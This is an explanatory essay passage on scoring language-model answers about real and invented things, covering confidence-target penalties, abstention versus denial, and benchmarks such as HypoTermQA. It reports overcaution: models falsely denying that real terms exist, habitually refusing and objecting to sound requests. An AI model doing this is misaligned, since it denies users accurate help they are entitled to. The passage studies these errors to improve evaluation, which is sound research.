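Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model in the question how confident it should be before answering. If the required confidence is t, a correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The expected score of an answer with probability p of being right is

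p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 when t is 0.5, 3 when t is 0.75 and 9 when t is 0.9. With t at 0 there is no penalty, and the model should always make its best guess.

The same rule covers denials if "there is no such thing" can be a right answer on the test. Subtracting each penalty in the earlier calculation from 1 gives a score of 1 for a correct denial, 0 for an abstention and −9 for a false denial. These are the rule's scores when t is 0.9, so a model should deny that something exists only if it is more than 90 percent sure that it does not. Raising the penalty for a false denial from 10 to 30 in that calculation raises t to about 0.967.

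Right-or-wrong scoring rewards rash denials as well as fabrications. If a thing has a 40 percent chance of existing, a denial has an expected score of 0.6 and an abstention scores nothing. A mild penalty for wrong answers may not prevent this. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and gives nothing for an abstention, so answering raises the expected score whenever the model is more than 50 percent sure. On a test with invented things, this scoring would still favour denying something that has a 40 percent chance of existing.

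### Whether models respond to penalties

In their 2026 article, Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA, stating the scoring in each question. The models abstained more when the required confidence was higher, but not enough. With scoring equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, all four would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

The researchers also tried a simple safeguard. The model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. This cut errors but also reduced accuracy, so an ordinary accuracy ranking would discourage a developer from using it. When the questions stated the scoring, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty. (With no penalty, the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.)

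Models may have more trouble acting on their uncertainty than estimating it. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) finds that models' stated confidence and its accuracy change little as penalties rise, so worse estimates do not explain why the models fail to abstain. Training might help, but it has proved difficult. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) aims to train one model to follow any stated target with the t/(1 − t) penalty, and describes an earlier attempt in which the model could not learn a consistent strategy across targets.

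*Incentives or Ontology?*, a 2025 rebuttal, raises the more basic objection that rewarding abstention cannot work as hoped, because a language model cannot detect that it lacks grounds for an answer. That goes too far, since researchers have found internal signals for unfamiliar names in Gemma 2 and other models. But the objection has some force for denials, because those signals alone cannot justify saying that something does not exist.

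Wagner's results also suggest that doubt about an answer differs from doubt about the question. On the Reddit questions, a model's confidence in its answer hardly helped to identify false assumptions, with AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.58. Simple classifiers using the model's hidden states reached 0.69 to 0.78. Wagner then used such a classifier to choose which questions Llama should check for false assumptions. Llama challenged 42 percent of the false assumptions and only 14 percent of the sound questions. That is a large improvement, but if a quarter of the questions have a false assumption, half of the challenges would still be mistaken.

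### Scoring the three replies separately

A penalty for wrong answers helps only if the test counts a false denial as wrong. Many tests, including PhantomBench, do not separate denials from abstentions. The grading instructions in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) count questioning a false premise as an abstention. *KGHaluBench* (2026), which asks models for short overviews of named things, sorts replies only into "Answered" and "Abstained", and counts a reply that withholds the requested information as abstaining.

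Suppose two models take a test with 100 invented things and 100 rare real ones. Both fabricate details about 5 of the invented things and answer questions about 40 of the real ones. For everything else, one model replies that it doesn't know and the other that there is no such thing. If the test counts these replies as the same, both models get the same score. Under the penalties used earlier, the first model gets a penalty of 155 for its 155 abstentions. The second gets no penalty for its 95 correct denials but 600 for its 60 false ones. If the test included only the invented things, the second model would look better.

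Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel (2024) come closest to separating all three in *HypoTermQA*. They had GPT-3.5 invent terms from common words, kept 784 that did not appear in an exact-phrase web search, and wrote questions that combined each with a real term from Wikipedia. One question mentions Platypus, a real language model, alongside an invented one called Wolf. A separate model then labels whether a reply accepts each term, denies that it exists or says it is unknown.

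| What the reply does | Real term | Invented term |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts that it exists | Valid if the meaning is right, otherwise a hallucination | Hallucination |
| States that it is unknown | Irrelevant | Valid |
| Denies that it exists | Hallucination | Valid |

For real terms, the scoring treats a false denial as an error and an abstention as merely unhelpful. For invented terms, it gives denials and abstentions the same credit, although a correct denial is more useful. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B falsely denied real terms 5 to 9 percent of the time and failed to detect invented ones more than 40 percent of the time. Orca 2, a family of smaller models, was better at detecting invented terms but also denied real ones more often. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel suggest that training had taught models to refuse habitually. These models are from 2023, so the rates are outdated, but the labels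 would work just as well for current models.

Other tests measure part of what is needed. *RPCBench* uses paired requests to measure how often a model objects to a sound request. *FPCO-Dialog* (2026) does the same for models that discuss images, by counting "corrections" in turns where the user has made no mistake. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) labels references as existing, unresolved or fabricated. A check found that 97 percent of the "existing" labels and 88 percent of the "fabricated" ones were right. The unresolved group contained both real works with incomplete details and invented ones that resembled other records, so leaving it undecided avoided many errors in both directions.

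A fuller test would include well-known real things, rare real things and invented ones. For each group, it would report how often a model gave correct details, fabricated, abstained and denied. Anyone who knows how often users ask about each group could then weight these rates accordingly, and by how serious each error is for their own use. The test would also need a rule for ambiguous replies such as "I can find no record of it".

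The answer key needs a date as well. One item in *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) is a request to compare Gemini 4.5 with GPT-6.5, which the key marks as false because neither version exists. If Google and OpenAI release models under those names, the reply in the key will become a false denial, but the test will still score it as correct.
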